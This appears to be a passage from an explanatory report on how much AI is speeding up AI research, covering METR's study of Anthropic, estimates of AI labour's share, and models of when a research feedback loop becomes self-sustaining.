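Time can also limit progress, because adding researchers does not by itself shorten a long training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that a lab can partly work around this by improving one model repeatedly through post-training, or by using its efficiency gains to make runs shorter. Nobody has measured how much either approach can help.

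### How much research AI does

Until recently, the labour in these formulas came from people. Chan and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The estimate counts work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each task, so the figure depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

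The share of tasks that AI leads differs from the gain in labour it produces. If people once did all the work and now spend all their time on the 74% that AI doesn't lead, they can do that part about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This leaves out the help AI gives people with their own tasks, which seems to matter more at present. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

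An estimate based on the amount of code is higher. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under all the standard economic models he tried, this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. That is a big assumption, since coding agents can easily produce more lines than a task needs. Kwa, who works at METR, says that colleagues there disagree with his conclusion.

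Running more copies of an AI system affects a projection differently from making the system more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets the same chips supply more AI labour and reduces the share of tasks that need people. If that share is one half, even unlimited AI labour can only double output, because people still have to do their half. If a more capable model reduces the share to a tenth, the limit rises to tenfold. The paper leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of it would be an additional limit.

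### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on a lab's progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

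METR's main conclusion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

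The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises the same concern about an earlier acceleration, which seems to have begun with the reasoning models of 2024. That acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up progress without much help from AI labour.

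A twofold acceleration in capability would require a larger acceleration in A. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Suppose A had been tripling each year and training compute quadrupling, so effective compute grew 12-fold. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling its pace requires effective compute to grow 144-fold (12²) a year. If training compute still quadruples, A has to grow 36-fold. If the index accelerated by 1.4× instead, A would need to grow only about 8-fold. These starting rates are round numbers, but they show that a fairly small difference in the index's acceleration can greatly change an estimate of algorithmic progress.

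METR had considered an acceleration unlikely unless other inputs grew remarkably fast, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its summary. In the Jones model, raising the growth of A from threefold to 36-fold a year takes about 3.3 times the planned research effort if λ is 1, and more than ten times if λ is 0.5. METR says its estimate could be too high, for example because progress at Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, or too low, for example because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

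Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own speedup in informal polls, up to 12 times with the latest model, according to Infobae. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. METR's central estimate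 therefore deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, but less than a study whose data others could reanalyse.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

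### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments, which is the basis of Tadepalli's objection.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

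software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose effective labour and research compute both rise by the same factor, and together cause 80% of the acceleration. AI labour's share is then 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. The lab might not have bought the extra compute without AI, so whether to count it in AI's share is partly a matter of definition. But a projection of what happens when compute stops growing should leave it out. On this calculation, AI labour alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 2^0.44, or about 1.4, instead of 2.

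OpenAI, by contrast, credits its acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute, which is a reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry. This doesn't contradict METR, which studied a different company and a broader measure of capability. Some of the research behind OpenAI's models probably began before coding agents were very useful.

Experiments could still come to limit progress at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experimental compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A 12-month outlook is also weak evidence about long-run σ, because complements can look like substitutes until one of them runs short.

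### When acceleration sustains itself

Better models do more research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if this loop would keep speeding up progress with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Progress could slow even at a lab that had replaced every researcher with AI, if ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved.

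The condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (growth in research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of growth in A) > 1

Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and growth is measured in natural logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues use the relationship between compute and scores to estimate the last quantity at about 6.5, so doubling A adds about 4.5 points. If r = 1, the middle quantity has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

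If A rises 1%, the index rises by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15.4% to research effort, effort rises 1%, and with r = 1 this eventually raises A by another 1%. Each gain then produces another of the same size. If each point adds less, successive gains shrink toward zero.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, 16 points below Claude Opus 4.8:

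ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

That is well short of 15%. The loop's strength is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so a 1% gain leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop below the threshold can more than double the effect of each discovery.

The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains. The fourfold figure also refers to people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If people account for a third of research effort and σ is 1, making them four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. However, Cunningham and colleagues believe that each new point now adds more than earlier ones did, which a two-year average would hide.

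The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Each point has to add 36% to research effort if r is 0.43, but only 7% if r is 2.1, in which case the estimate of 9% would already be enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on r being below about 1.8.

The 15% figure can also be checked against spending. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of one capability point on research effort equals AI labour's share of the research budget multiplied by a quality exponent for AI workers, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. Even with the higher exponent, AI labour would have to take up about half of the budget for the effect to reach 15%. With the lower one, no share short of the whole budget would be enough. No lab publishes this share, and the exponent comes from old studies, but the calculation suggests looking for AI labour's share of research spending in a company's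 accounts.

A fixed supply of experimental compute raises the bar further. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for a lab whose AI systems can do everything its researchers do, while its compute stays the same:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With a weight of one-third, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

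Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other limits appeared. If σ is 1 and labour's weight is a third, an r of 1.9 isn't nearly enough.

Even a strong feedback loop may produce only a burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each part uses half of the compute, AI can cut the total by no more than half, even if the part it improves ends up using almost none. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as in writing faster kernels, but there the chip's peak speed limits the gains.

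Money can strengthen the loop, because more capable models bring in more revenue or investment, which the company can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger version of their model but don't estimate it. It is slower than the research loop, since a lab has to wait for chips and data centres, but it already contributes to the growth of frontier labs' budgets.

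### Does METR's study change the answer?

Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September 2026, before METR's findings. A doubled pace might seem to prove that the threshold is behind us, but a loop below the threshold can also double the pace. If r is 1 and outside inputs keep growing as before, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of capability growth by

1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

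We can turn this around and ask how strong the loop would have to be to produce each pace that METR considers plausible:

| Eventual pace relative to the old one | Strength of the loop | Growth in effort per capability point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.23 | 4% |
| 2× | 0.50 | 8% |
| 3× | 0.67 | 10% |
| No limit | 1 | 15% |

On this reading, METR's range fits the earlier estimate of 9% quite well and stays below the threshold. If AI causes less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the loop is even weaker.

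However, the calculation assumes that the loop has already taken full effect. If A responds to effort with a delay of years, as in the slowdown example, a lab that doubles its pace within a year may have a much stronger loop than the calculation implies, one that has only begun to work. One measurement of the pace isn't enough to distinguish a weak loop near its limit from a strong one that has just started. There are signs that the pace has recently increased further, which would favour the strong loop, but METR could not publish most of the evidence.

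METR's study therefore makes a substantial feedback effect more credible than the engineers' own estimates did, but it doesn't show that the effect sustains itself. In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of only 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave only 8%. The top of the range in METR's study would already amount to such a tripling at one company.

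The strength of the loop matters most if compute stops growing. Suppose training and experimental compute stay fixed, staff doubles every year, people count for a third of research effort, and r is 1. With a loop strength of 0.5, A would eventually grow only about 1.6× a year, down from 3× in the past, even though AI doubles the effect of the lab's own efforts. With a strength above 1, progress would keep accelerating on the same chips. To tell these cases apart, a lab could give randomly chosen teams a new model while others kept the old one, hold staff and compute constant, and measure how much more the first group improved A.
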